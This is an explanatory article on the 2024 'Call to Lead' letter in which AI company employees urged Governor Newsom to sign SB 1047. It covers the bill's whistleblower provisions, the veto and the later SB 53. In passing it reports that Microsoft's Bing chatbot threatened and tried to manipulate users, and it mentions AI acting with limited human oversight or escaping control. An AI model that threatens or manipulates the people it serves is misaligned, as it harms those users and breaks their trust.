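# The "Call to Lead" letter: AI company employees and California's SB 1047

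## What was SB 1047, and what would it have changed for AI company employees?

The Call to Lead letter, published on 9 September 2024, asked California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to sign SB 1047, a state bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models. More than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI signed the letter. Some signatories worked for companies that opposed the bill. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, and a narrower law, SB 53, followed a year later.

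Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. The bill would have required developers of very large models to guard against catastrophes and barred them from silencing or punishing employees who told the state about dangers. Little of the public debate was about the employee provisions. Meta, Microsoft and Google barely mentioned them in their long letters to lawmakers, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024).

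### Which models, and which harms

Most AI systems fell outside the bill. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to "covered models", which a company could produce in two ways. It could train a new model with more than 10^26 computing operations, at a cost above $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. Or it could fine-tune an existing covered model (train it on further data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million. From 2027 a state body, the Government Operations Agency, could have changed the computing thresholds. The dollar amounts would have changed only with inflation.

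These thresholds were high for 2024. In June, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated that the most advanced models had used about a tenth of the computing power needed to qualify, so as far as the committee knew, no existing model would have been covered. It also thought GPT-4, then OpenAI's best-known model, was unlikely to be capable of the harms in question.

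The harms were extreme too. A "critical harm" was one that a covered model, or a copy or modified version of it, caused or "materially enabled", and it had to fall into one of four categories:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that a model carried out or gave precise instructions for;
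- harm on the same scale from a model that acted with limited human oversight, where the same conduct by a person would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence;
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The bill did not count harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, or harm from combining the model with other software if the model did not materially contribute to that harm.

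### What developers would have had to do

Before training a model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse and be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy of the model it controlled. Open-source developers had worried about copies that other people had downloaded, but the shutdown duty did not cover those. The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol that set out how it would test for critical harms and when it would shut a model down, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether it had followed the protocol.

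The developer would then have had to carry out the protocol as written and make senior staff responsible for compliance. It would also have had to publish a redacted copy and show the full one to the state's Attorney General on request. For employees, the duty to carry out the protocol was perhaps the most consequential in the bill, because it would have made a company's own safety promises legally binding.

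The bill would have imposed more duties before a company released the model or used it for anything beyond training and evaluation, including work inside the company. The developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable a critical harm, keep records of the tests detailed enough for others to repeat them, and put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not have released the model or used it in these ways.

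The bill's standard throughout was "reasonable care", which Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at one of the bill's sponsors, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* as the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. The idea was an old one in California, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee noted that people there are already liable for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. Under SB 1047, a court would have considered the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how it compared with the protocols of companies with similarly powerful models.

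Within 30 days of releasing a covered model, and every year after that, the developer would have had to send the Attorney General a statement of compliance signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. From 1 January 2026, it would also have had to hire an outside auditor each year. It would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model. The bill also required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model, and called for a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster.

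The Attorney General could have sued for damages, a court order, or a civil penalty. The penalty was capped at 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation, and 30 per cent for later ones. For a model at the $100 million threshold, that meant at most $10 million the first time and $30 million after that. These penalties would have applied only if a violation caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, so a company would not have been fined merely for neglecting its protocol.

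### The gap in whistleblower law

California already had a general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, employers may not forbid employees to report to the authorities what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the law, or punish them for doing so. The statute also protects reports to a superior.

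The words "violation of the law" were a problem for AI workers. The big developers had made safety and testing commitments to the White House and at international summits, but these were voluntary, so an employee who saw a company break one would often have had no illegal act to report. A group of current and former OpenAI and Google employees made this complaint in an open letter in June 2024.

*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, from the Institute for Law & AI, describes a second gap in the statute. The statute covers employees but not contractors, whom AI companies often use to probe models for dangerous abilities. The institute contrasts California with New York, where the law also protects people who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Wiener's proposal therefore had a precedent, though not one written for AI.

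Contracts also discouraged employees from speaking out. OpenAI had required departing staff to sign non-disparagement agreements, promises not to criticise the company, or forfeit stock options that could be worth millions of dollars. It dropped the terms after Vox, a news site, reported them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly's privacy committee, told The Markup that she had helped add the whistleblower protections to SB 1047 because insiders felt muzzled by such agreements.

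### What the bill offered employees

The whistleblower section applied to any developer of a covered model and to its contractors and subcontractors. It protected their employees, and it defined "employee" broadly to include corporate officers and any contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the risk of critical harm.

An employee could report that the developer was breaking its safety duties under the bill, or that an AI model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, "even if the employer is not out of compliance with any law". The second ground closed the gap. It also applied to models too small to be covered models, as long as the employer also had a covered model.

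The report had to go to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, the state official who enforces employment law. The employee needed "reasonable cause to believe" that the information pointed to a breach or a danger, the same test as in the existing statute. The bill would still have protected an employee whose belief was reasonable but mistaken.

The employer could not block such a report, by contract or otherwise, or retaliate against the employee for making it. An employee who faced retaliation could ask a court for an immediate order against the company. The fine was small. The bill used the Labor Code penalty, which the Institute for Law & AI puts at up to $10,000 per violation. The Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner could also publish a complaint, with confidential and dangerous details removed, if they thought this served the public. But the section did not give employees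 a new right to talk to journalists or release former staff from a promise not to criticise the company in public.

Developers also had to set up an internal channel for anonymous reports. The bar here was lower, since the employee only had to believe in good faith that the information showed one of the following:

- a breach of the bill's safety duties or of any other law;
- false or misleading statements about the safety protocol;
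- a failure to tell employees about known risks.

The bill would have required the company to give the person who made a report an update on its investigation at least once a month. The company would also have had to send the reports and its responses every quarter to officers and directors not implicated in the complaint, and keep the records for seven years. Contractors' employees could also have used the reporting channel, and the company would have had to tell everyone working on covered models about these rights.

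The bill's explicit ban on retaliation covered only reports to the two state officials. Someone who reported a lawful but dangerous practice through the internal channel, and whose name then leaked, would have had a weaker retaliation claim than someone who had gone straight to the Attorney General.

### A skipped safety test, with and without the bill

Suppose a company promises in its protocol that, before every release, staff will test whether the new model could help someone make a biological weapon. The company rushes a release, and an engineer who looks for the results afterward finds that nobody ran the test.

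Without SB 1047, the protocol is voluntary, and the company would break a promise by skipping the test but probably wouldn't violate a statute. The engineer can complain to a manager. If she writes to the Attorney General, the Labor Code protects her only if she has reasonable cause to think that the company broke some law, so she would be risking her job on whether a lawyer could identify one. Her employment contract may forbid her to disclose the matter at all.

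Under SB 1047, if the model is large enough to be covered, the company has broken the law by not following its protocol as written. She can report this anonymously inside the company and wait for the monthly updates. She can also go straight to the Attorney General, and no term in her contract can stop her. The missing test is sufficient grounds for a report, even if she can't show that the model is dangerous. If the company fires her for reporting it, she can ask a court to intervene.

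The bill would have done more to protect the engineer than to punish her employer, because the consequences for the company are less certain. The Attorney General could demand the full protocol, but could seek the large penalty only if the omission did harm or posed an imminent threat. A court order to run the test or withdraw the model would also be hard to get because, as Calvin pointed out, California courts grant such orders only against acts that threaten irreparable injury.

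Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit OpenAI in 2024, alleged that in 2022 Microsoft had deployed an early OpenAI model to a few thousand users in India without approval. He told reporters that SB 1047 would have either prevented this or led an employee to report it promptly.

Under the final text, the whistleblower section probably would not have applied to OpenAI in 2022. It bound only developers of covered models, and if the best models of mid-2024 were at a tenth of the threshold, OpenAI is very unlikely to have had a covered model in 2022. For the same reason, Newsom's signature would not have protected every AI worker at once. Workers would have gained the rights when their company trained its first model above the threshold.

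### From introduction to the governor's desk

The bill took seven months to reach Newsom. The dates and votes below come from the legislative history in BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*, except for the deadline, which is from Economic Security California Action's *Assembly Advances SB1047 Positioning California as the Leader in AI Safety* (2024).

| Date in 2024 | Step |
|---|---|
| 7 February | Wiener introduces the bill |
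| 21 May | The Senate passes it, 32–1 |
| 15 August | An Assembly committee approves it with major amendments, 11–3 |
| 28 August | The Assembly passes it, 48–16 |
| 29 August | The Senate accepts the Assembly's changes, 30–9 |
| 9 September | The bill goes to Newsom at 3 p.m. |
| 30 September | Last day for Newsom to act |

The bill's whistleblower protections expanded as it moved through the legislature. The version before the privacy committee in June protected reports to the Attorney General that a developer was out of compliance, and Wiener promised the committee that he would expand the protections. By the end of the summer, the bill also covered reports of dangers that broke no law.

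Most of the August amendments, however, made the bill less strict. Bustamante (2024), in *[US] California Governor vetoes AI safety bill*, reports that Wiener made them in response to industry advice, and Calvin lists them. They removed the Frontier Model Division, a planned regulator, and gave its main tasks to the Government Operations Agency. They removed the penalty of perjury for false statements to the state, which had let opponents claim that developers could go to jail. They ended civil penalties for violations that did no harm and posed no imminent threat, and they replaced "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe with the more familiar "reasonable care". They also added the $10 million floor for fine-tuning, to reassure people who build on open-source models. The change for whistleblowers was modest. Contractors no longer had to run their own reporting channels and could send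 their staff to the developer's.

Nine senators voted against the softer bill, compared with one against the original. Three advocacy groups sponsored it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio backed it, as did Elon Musk, and Anthropic gave it cautious support. OpenAI, Meta, Google and the startup incubator Y Combinator opposed it. Fortune (2024) reported that prominent California Democrats, including Nancy Pelosi, also opposed it. The bill reached Newsom on the afternoon of 9 September, and he had three weeks to sign it, veto it or let it become law without his signature.

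## Who signed the letter, and what did it argue?

Reports differ on how many people signed the Call to Lead letter. The San Francisco Standard, a local news site, counted 113 current and former AI company employees, and Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* gives the same number. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* gives "around 120". On the day of the veto, the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action (2024), wrote of "120+ employees at frontier AI companies" in their press release *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates*. People may have kept signing after the Standard counted, and Axios may have rounded up. The sponsors' wording is misleading because some of the signatories were former employees.

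According to the Standard, 37 of the 113 signatories, about a third, worked for companies that opposed the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. The others included staff of companies that had not opposed the bill, such as Anthropic, as well as former employees.

The 37 signatories were a tiny part of their companies' workforces. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had well over a thousand staff in 2024, so the Standard's breakdown includes fewer than 2 per cent of either workforce. Meta had tens of thousands of employees. These numbers don't show what most staff thought, since those who did not sign may have disagreed, agreed but kept quiet, or never seen the letter.

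Some people signed anonymously, which hid their names from their managers but also kept readers from checking who they were. They had some reason for caution. Tech.co thought the OpenAI signatories might face the anger of the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, given how OpenAI had treated departing staff. SB 1047 would not have protected them, since its whistleblower section covered reports to state officials, not public letters about legislation.

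### The best-known names

| Signatory | Work | Had led safety research? |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Turing Award winner, formerly of Google Brain | No |
| Jan Leike | Former co-lead of OpenAI's Superalignment team, by then at Anthropic | Yes |
| Chris Olah | Co-founder of Anthropic | Yes |
| Rob Keele | Head of legal at xAI | No |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Former governance researcher at OpenAI | No |
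| William Saunders | Former interpretability lead at OpenAI | Yes |
| Scott Aaronson | Quantum complexity theorist who spent two years at OpenAI | No |

Leike's team had worked on how to control AI systems smarter than people. Olah and Saunders worked on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Saunders's title in the table comes from the bill's sponsors. He used a more modest one, "Member of Technical Staff".

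Aaronson's *In Support of SB 1047* explained that he had just finished a two-year leave at OpenAI, where most of his colleagues on the Superalignment team had since left. He was grateful to the company but felt free to disagree with it in public, because it had never offered him equity or asked him to sign a non-disparagement agreement.

None of these seven still worked for a company that opposed the bill. Keele's employer, xAI, belonged to Elon Musk, who supported the bill, and Anthropic had given it cautious support. The 37 signatories at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta took the larger professional risk, and the press did not name most of them.

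### The argument

The passages that Axios and Tech.co quoted make a short argument:

1. The most powerful AI models "may soon pose severe risks", such as wider access to biological weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.
2. It is "feasible and appropriate" for the companies to test whether their models can cause severe harm, and to put reasonable safeguards in place.
3. SB 1047 "represents a meaningful step forward", so Newsom should sign it.

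This argument is incomplete. If the risks are real and the tests are feasible, companies ought to run the tests, but that doesn't show that the state should make them. A law adds something only if companies would otherwise skip the tests, or ignore or hide the results. Saunders and Kokotajlo had sent Newsom and the leaders of the legislature their own letter on 22 August, the *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024), which argued that OpenAI could not be trusted on this point.

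### How soon was "soon"?

Few people in the debate claimed that the models of 2024 could already cause a critical harm. The bill's sponsors wrote in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* that models did not yet have such extreme capabilities, but that those trained "in the next couple of years" might. Saunders and Kokotajlo agreed that nobody had yet built a truly dangerous system.

Opponents took this as a reason to wait. In *2025 Business Issues* (2025), the California Chamber of Commerce objected to regulating a technology that did not exist over threats that "in no way appear to be imminent". A commenter on Aaronson's blog post compared the bill to regulating the first car makers before anyone had died in a car accident. Aaronson replied that people who find the idea of serious harm ridiculous should not mind a liability law, because it would cost companies little unless the harm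 happened. He was only partly right, because companies would have had to write protocols, run tests and hire auditors whether or not anything went wrong.

The signatories' forecast is almost impossible to refute because they wrote "may". A better test is whether the two dangers they named have grown. By 2025, the California State Senate was circulating the finding that AI companies' own reporting revealed "concerning capability jumps across threat categories".

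The forecast about cyberattacks has held up well. On 3 September 2026, almost two years after the letter, the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) cited recent reports of AI agents "hacking companies in the real world". In November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks...* (2026).

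An attack on infrastructure is not necessarily a critical harm under SB 1047. The British agency thought that the attacks were faster and cheaper than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Some attackers used cheap open models, and a law about models that cost more than $100 million to train might not have applied to these.

The evidence on biological weapons is more mixed. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. But the trial tested only novices using mid-2025 models, so it can't settle what a trained biologist could do with a later model. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic treated its model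 as having reached the lower of its two risk thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which covers weapons that already exist. This was the company's judgement about risk, not a measurement of how many more people could now make a weapon.

### Were tests and safeguards feasible?

Some signatories knew the subject first-hand from doing safety research at these companies. Saunders and Kokotajlo noted that OpenAI and other developers had already largely agreed to the bill's requirements in their voluntary commitments. Anthropic, which had asked for amendments and got some of them, concluded that the bill "presents a feasible compliance burden".

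*California's SB 1047 Moves Closer to Changing the AI Landscape*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that the bill imposed safety protocols that experts had not agreed on and nobody had fully worked out. This criticism has some merit, because the science of testing models for dangerous abilities was young in 2024. But the bill let each developer choose its own tests.

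Open models were a harder problem because anyone can download and alter a model once a company publishes its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Nick Moran, another of Aaronson's readers, pointed out that the developer would have had to guard against everything others could do to the model with less than $10 million of fine-tuning. For other kinds of modification, the developer would have been responsible no matter how much they cost. Moran could not see how anyone could test for all of that, and concluded that the bill in effect outlawed publishing a covered model's weights.

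Aaronson largely accepted that the bill could stop companies from publishing the weights of dangerous models, and he defended that result. He imagined a company that finds its model can help start a pandemic, trains it to refuse such requests, and then publishes the weights. A second person uses a day of computing time to remove the refusals, and a third uses the altered model to kill ten million people. Only the third person meant to kill, but Aaronson thought the company had also been reckless if it knew how easily someone could remove the safeguard. He wrote that if the bill would have stopped the company from publishing, that was "the intended effect".

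So the signatories had a strong case about models that a company keeps on its own servers, where it can monitor users and withdraw access. If an open model proved dangerous in tests, the only reasonable safeguard might have been not to release it. People who build on open models had good reason to care about that, but the passages in the press do not mention it.

### Was the bill a meaningful step?

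The letter's phrase "meaningful step" was modest, and supporters outside the companies described the bill similarly. Axios reported that a group of academics, including the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, had called the bill a "solid step forward" while admitting that it did not address every risk.

Aaronson thought SB 1047 did "remarkably little" for a bill that had caused such a fight. For someone who expects AI to improve itself suddenly and escape control, he wrote, the bill might be no more than tissue paper in front of a tank. He thought it would help most if the dangers grew slowly enough for governments to respond in stages, as they had with earlier technologies.

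A reader who signed as Neil argued that the bill could make things worse. After an accident, a company's best defence would be that it had done what everyone else did, so all the companies would file nearly the same safety plan. A flaw in that plan would make them all fail in the same way. The final text partly supports this worry, because a court would have compared each developer's protocol with its competitors' protocols. But the comparison could also have raised standards, since one company's better protocol would have made its rivals' look careless.

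Others accepted the need for regulation but objected to California doing it. The American Enterprise Institute's article argued that if the models really were so dangerous, a single state should not regulate them. Saunders and Kokotajlo answered that Congress had shown no willingness to pass meaningful AI rules, and that if it ever did, a federal law could override California's. Aaronson answered similarly that people serious about a problem could not turn down a real improvement for an ideal one that nobody was offering.

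Opponents also wrote to the governor. The open letter *Please Veto Senate Bill 1047* called the bill "fraught with unintended consequences", under a heading that called for higher standards in California's AI safety laws. Some of the bill's opponents therefore also presented themselves as supporters of AI safety.

### Insiders against other experts

Employees of AI companies can know things that outsiders don't, such as how a model behaved before release and whether staff had time to test it. They were therefore well placed to judge whether testing was feasible, but had less of an advantage in judging how a court would read the bill or how the bill would affect start-ups.

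The signatories were also self-selected. Nobody polled the companies' staff, and people who already worried about AI catastrophe were the most likely to sign. Fortune (2024) reported that groups with ties to effective altruism had backed SB 1047. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the ways to do the most good, and some of its members regard AI as a threat to human survival. Critics told the magazine that focusing too much on that threat would produce laws that stifle innovation. Shared beliefs don't make the signatories wrong, but they mean the 113 signatures can't be counted as independent judgements. Concern inside the companies later spread. Fortune (2026) covered a July 2026 statement signed by more than 1,200 AI lab employees, including executives.

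The quoted sentences contain no test results or incidents, so readers had to take much of the letter's argument on trust. Some signatories had faced this criticism before. When Kokotajlo and other former OpenAI staff first went public in 2024, Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* warned that anyone hoping for "jaw-dropping allegations" would probably be disappointed. Confidentiality may partly explain the lack of detail. Even Aaronson, who had not signed a promise to avoid criticism, said he would not share confidential information.

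Several of the field's most respected researchers opposed the bill. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a co-winner of the Turing Award with Hinton, suggested that the bill would kill open-source AI. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, wanted narrower rules against particular abuses such as deepfake pornography. Fei-Fei Li, who co-directs an AI institute at Stanford University, argued that the bill would "shackle open-source development", according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). She expected developers to avoid building on a model that its maker might have to shut down, and thought universities and public researchers would suffer most. The final text limited the shutdown duty, which addressed some of these concerns.

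People on both sides had interests at stake. LeCun's employer published open models and opposed the bill, and Li was reportedly building an AI start-up. Olah and Keele held senior posts at companies whose leaders favoured the bill. The 37 signatories who took a position against their employers' are harder to dismiss as self-interested, because they had little obvious to gain. Their signatures are good evidence that they were sincere, but not that they were right about the bill.

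LeCun and Li were mostly worried about the bill's effect on open models, while the signatories were mostly worried that very powerful models might harm the public. Both concerns could have been valid, and counting the eminent people on each side doesn't settle how much openness to give up for how much safety.

### The whistleblower case

The sentences that Axios and Tech.co quoted from the letter don't mention whistleblowers. Axios mentioned the bill's whistleblower protections in its own summary of why the story mattered. Former insiders made their fullest argument for these protections in the August letter by Saunders and Kokotajlo, which the bill's sponsors posted on their website as *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* (2024).

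The two men wrote that they had joined OpenAI to help make its systems safe, and had resigned because they "lost trust" that it would develop them safely, honestly and responsibly. They began their case for the bill by arguing that if a developer does something seriously unsafe, its employees will be the first to know. Unless those employees can speak, the public depends on what the company chooses to disclose, so silencing them "puts everyone at risk".

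They then listed reasons not to rely on OpenAI's word:

- The company had made them choose between their equity and the right to criticise it.
- It had claimed strict internal security despite a major breach, and had fired a colleague partly for raising concerns about security.
- The early deployment in India, which involved GPT-4, had broken the company's own safety procedures.
- OpenAI had supplied the technology for Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened users and tried to manipulate them.
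- Prominent safety researchers had left. One was Leike, who said on resigning that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

Saunders and Kokotajlo conceded that none of this had caused a catastrophe, but they attributed that to the weakness of the models rather than to the companies' precautions.

The non-disparagement terms are the signatories' best evidence, because OpenAI used them to make criticism very expensive. The Markup reported that former staff had also filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of financial markets.

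SB 1047 would have fixed only part of what Saunders and Kokotajlo described, because it protected reports to state officials but not public criticism. The colleague who lost his job would have had no clear claim under the bill if he had raised his concerns only inside OpenAI. Saunders and Kokotajlo argued that this limit was a strength of the bill because it also protected companies' legitimate secrets.

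They sharply criticized OpenAI for opposing the bill. Altman had called for regulation in front of Congress, they wrote, but now opposed a bill that mostly required what his company said it already did. They dismissed the warning that AI developers would leave California, because the bill applied to any company doing business in the state, wherever it was based. They added that OpenAI had made a similar threat over the European Union's AI Act and had not left. They contrasted OpenAI with Anthropic, which had raised specific concerns, asked for changes and then judged the bill probably beneficial. However, they disliked some of the changes Anthropic had won.

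Business Insider's *Former OpenAI researchers warn of 'catastrophic harm'* (2024) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson's reply: "We strongly disagree with the mischaracterization of our position on SB 1047." The spokesperson referred the outlet to a letter that Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, had sent Wiener a day before the two men wrote theirs. In it, Kwon supported some of the bill's safety provisions but wanted regulation at the federal level. The quoted reply did not address the non-disparagement terms or the fired colleague.

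## How did the companies and the governor respond, and what became law?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk had all taken positions on SB 1047 before the Call to Lead letter came out on 9 September 2024, so these positions were not replies to it. OpenAI wrote to Wiener on 21 August, and Musk endorsed the bill on 26 August. OpenAI also defended itself to Business Insider, in response to Saunders and Kokotajlo.

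The main documents that followed the letter record no direct reply from a company and no consequences for a signatory. Newsom did not mention the letter in his veto message. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action counted the employees among the bill's supporters in their press release on the veto, but did not report that anyone had suffered for signing. They would have had good reason to publicise a sacking, but might not have heard about less visible consequences such as a missed promotion.

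### OpenAI's case for federal rules

In its letter to Wiener, signed by Jason Kwon, OpenAI (2024) argued for federal regulation partly on national security grounds. Kwon wrote that federal agencies had the expertise to handle chemical, biological and nuclear risks. He thought the country would be less well protected if states competed for the few people who understood these risks. He wanted states to keep to narrower subjects, such as deepfakes and bias in hiring.

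Kwon also warned that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. He quoted Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress, who saw a "real risk" that companies would incorporate elsewhere or not release their models in the state. Saunders and Kokotajlo pointed out that incorporating elsewhere would not have exempted companies from the bill. Withholding a model from California would have, but the company would have lost customers in an economy roughly the size of Germany's.

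Wiener agreed that Congress ought to act but did not expect it to. He told Bloomberg TV that "Congress has a very poor record in terms of regulating the tech sector" (Hetzner, 2024, *Elon Musk backs California’s AI safety bill, citing risk to the public*). He gave data privacy, social media and net neutrality as examples.

OpenAI's own letter gives Wiener's answer some support. The federal measures Kwon listed were mainly an executive order, voluntary commitments and three bills in Congress. As he described them, the bills would have backed the new US AI Safety Institute, widened access to research resources and improved AI education. None of that would have required a developer to test a model before releasing it. The next president could also easily undo the executive order, as Hetzner pointed out.

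Kwon did not mention the bill's whistleblower section or dispute the signatories' claim that testing was feasible. He wrote that the voluntary commitments reinforced what OpenAI already did.

### Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI

After the August amendments, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, judged that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". This was weaker than the signatories' request that Newsom sign it. Anthropic sounded even less supportive in a 2025 letter, reproduced by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), which referred to the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts".

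Google and Meta opposed the bill. On 12 July, Meta's Yann LeCun made his complaint about open-source AI and predicted that the bill would slow or stop innovation. The August amendments did not solve the problem of published weights, which mattered more to Meta than to companies that kept their models on their own servers.

Some opponents had called the bill an attempt by the big AI companies to write rules that would shut out smaller rivals. The blog Astral Codex Ten, which supported the bill, replied that three of the biggest companies had opposed it, which makes the charge hard to believe.

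Musk said the decision was "a tough call" but thought California should probably pass the bill because of the risk to the public. His company xAI, where the signatory Rob Keele was head of legal, had just opened a large computing cluster in Memphis, so the bill might well have applied to him. The company was also linked to the bill's sponsors through Dan Hendrycks, who founded the Center for AI Safety and, according to Astral Codex Ten, was Musk's safety adviser at xAI.

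### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, a day before his deadline. In his message to the Senate, Newsom (2024) accepted much of what the signatories had argued. He agreed that California could not wait "for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action", and he wrote that companies must adopt safety protocols. He also rejected OpenAI's main argument, writing that California had a role in AI risks that touched on national security and that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did nothing.

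Newsom did not share the signatories' view that SB 1047 was a meaningful step. Because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, he thought it could give the public "a false sense of security", when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He objected that the bill ignored how a model was used, applying strict standards to even a large model's most basic functions whether or not it made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He also wanted regulation to rest on empirical evidence about where AI capabilities were heading.

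Wiener replied the same day that the governor had faulted the bill because it "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". He called the suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd", and complained that Newsom's office had not raised these points while there was still time to amend it. He said the companies now faced no binding restrictions, because there were no binding federal rules either.

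The charge of inconsistency is only partly fair. A law based on risk could cover a dangerous small model and exempt a harmless large one, but Newsom did not say how the state would identify which models were dangerous. His argument about evidence was stronger, because the bill's sponsors conceded that the models of 2024 lacked the capabilities they feared. But the tests SB 1047 required would have produced some of the evidence he wanted.

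The blog Astral Codex Ten was harsher, but it exaggerated when it claimed that nobody actually opposed SB 1047 for failing to regulate small models. In their 2025 comments on SB 53, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups wrote that small developers could build risky models too, and that they had taken the same position on SB 1047. They may have found this a convenient argument against any bill.

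The blog made a stronger argument against regulating uses instead of models. If terrorists adapted a company's model to make a weapon, a law about uses would work only if the terrorists obeyed it. The blog also suggested that wealthy donors had swayed Newsom, but its account of the politics came from anonymous supporters of the bill.

### Was computing power the wrong measure?

Newsom's complaint about model size looks stronger now than it did in 2024. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published figures on the company's training in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Most of the Claude models released that year used fewer than 10^26 operations, SB 1047's threshold for new models, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). backslashN pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post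 on the forum LessWrong, that the figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first.

However, these were general models, some of them among the most capable of their time, rather than the small, specialised models Newsom had in mind. Kaplan attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, which let developers get more out of the same computing power. The threshold therefore became outdated mostly for a reason that Newsom did not give.

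"Most" also allows for exceptions. A commenter on backslashN's post thought Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, might have used more than 10^26 operations, and that Opus 5.5 probably had. If so, and if they cost enough, SB 1047 would have covered them. Anthropic's employees would then have had the bill's whistleblower protections, even for reports about the company's smaller models. But the company could have released those models without the tests the bill required.

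SB 1047 would have let the Government Operations Agency lower the computing threshold starting in 2027, but not the $100 million minimum cost. If the agency had cut the threshold to 10^25 operations, the bill still would not have covered a model trained with five times that amount for $60 million. As computing became cheaper, more models would have fallen below the minimum cost. The agency would also have gained this power too late to cover the Claude models of 2026.

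### From the working group to SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to work out how California should regulate frontier models. Its leaders were Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047. Their final report, published on 17 June 2025, recommended a "trust, but verify" approach, according to Senator Scott Wiener's press release *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*. The report did not endorse any bill.

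The experts also discussed the gap in whistleblower law that AI company employees had complained about in June 2024, and suggested that lawmakers consider protecting a wider range of reports. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes this passage but does not connect it with the Call to Lead letter.

Wiener built SB 53 on the experts' recommendations, and on 9 July 2025 he announced amendments that made it mainly a transparency bill (Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). Further amendments in September removed the audits that would have begun in 2030 and the protection for contractors, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that the bill had become weaker after lobbying by the technology industry. Newsom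 signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Over 10^26 operations; most duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Testing | Compulsory before release | Developer publishes its own approach and must follow it |
| Dangerous models | No release if an unreasonable risk remained | No ban on release |
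| Audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Liability for harm | Attorney General could sue for damages | No new liability |
| Largest penalty | 10% of training cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
| Whistleblowers | All employees, plus contractors and advisers working on critical harm | Only employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |

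SB 53 kept the 10^26 threshold that Newsom had criticised a year earlier and made it harder to change. The Department of Technology can recommend a new definition each year from 2027, but the legislature has to pass it. The revenue test also went against the advice of the experts, who had warned that small companies such as China's DeepSeek could build influential and risky models. A poorly chosen threshold does less damage in SB 53, though, because it requires much less of the companies it covers than SB 1047 would have.

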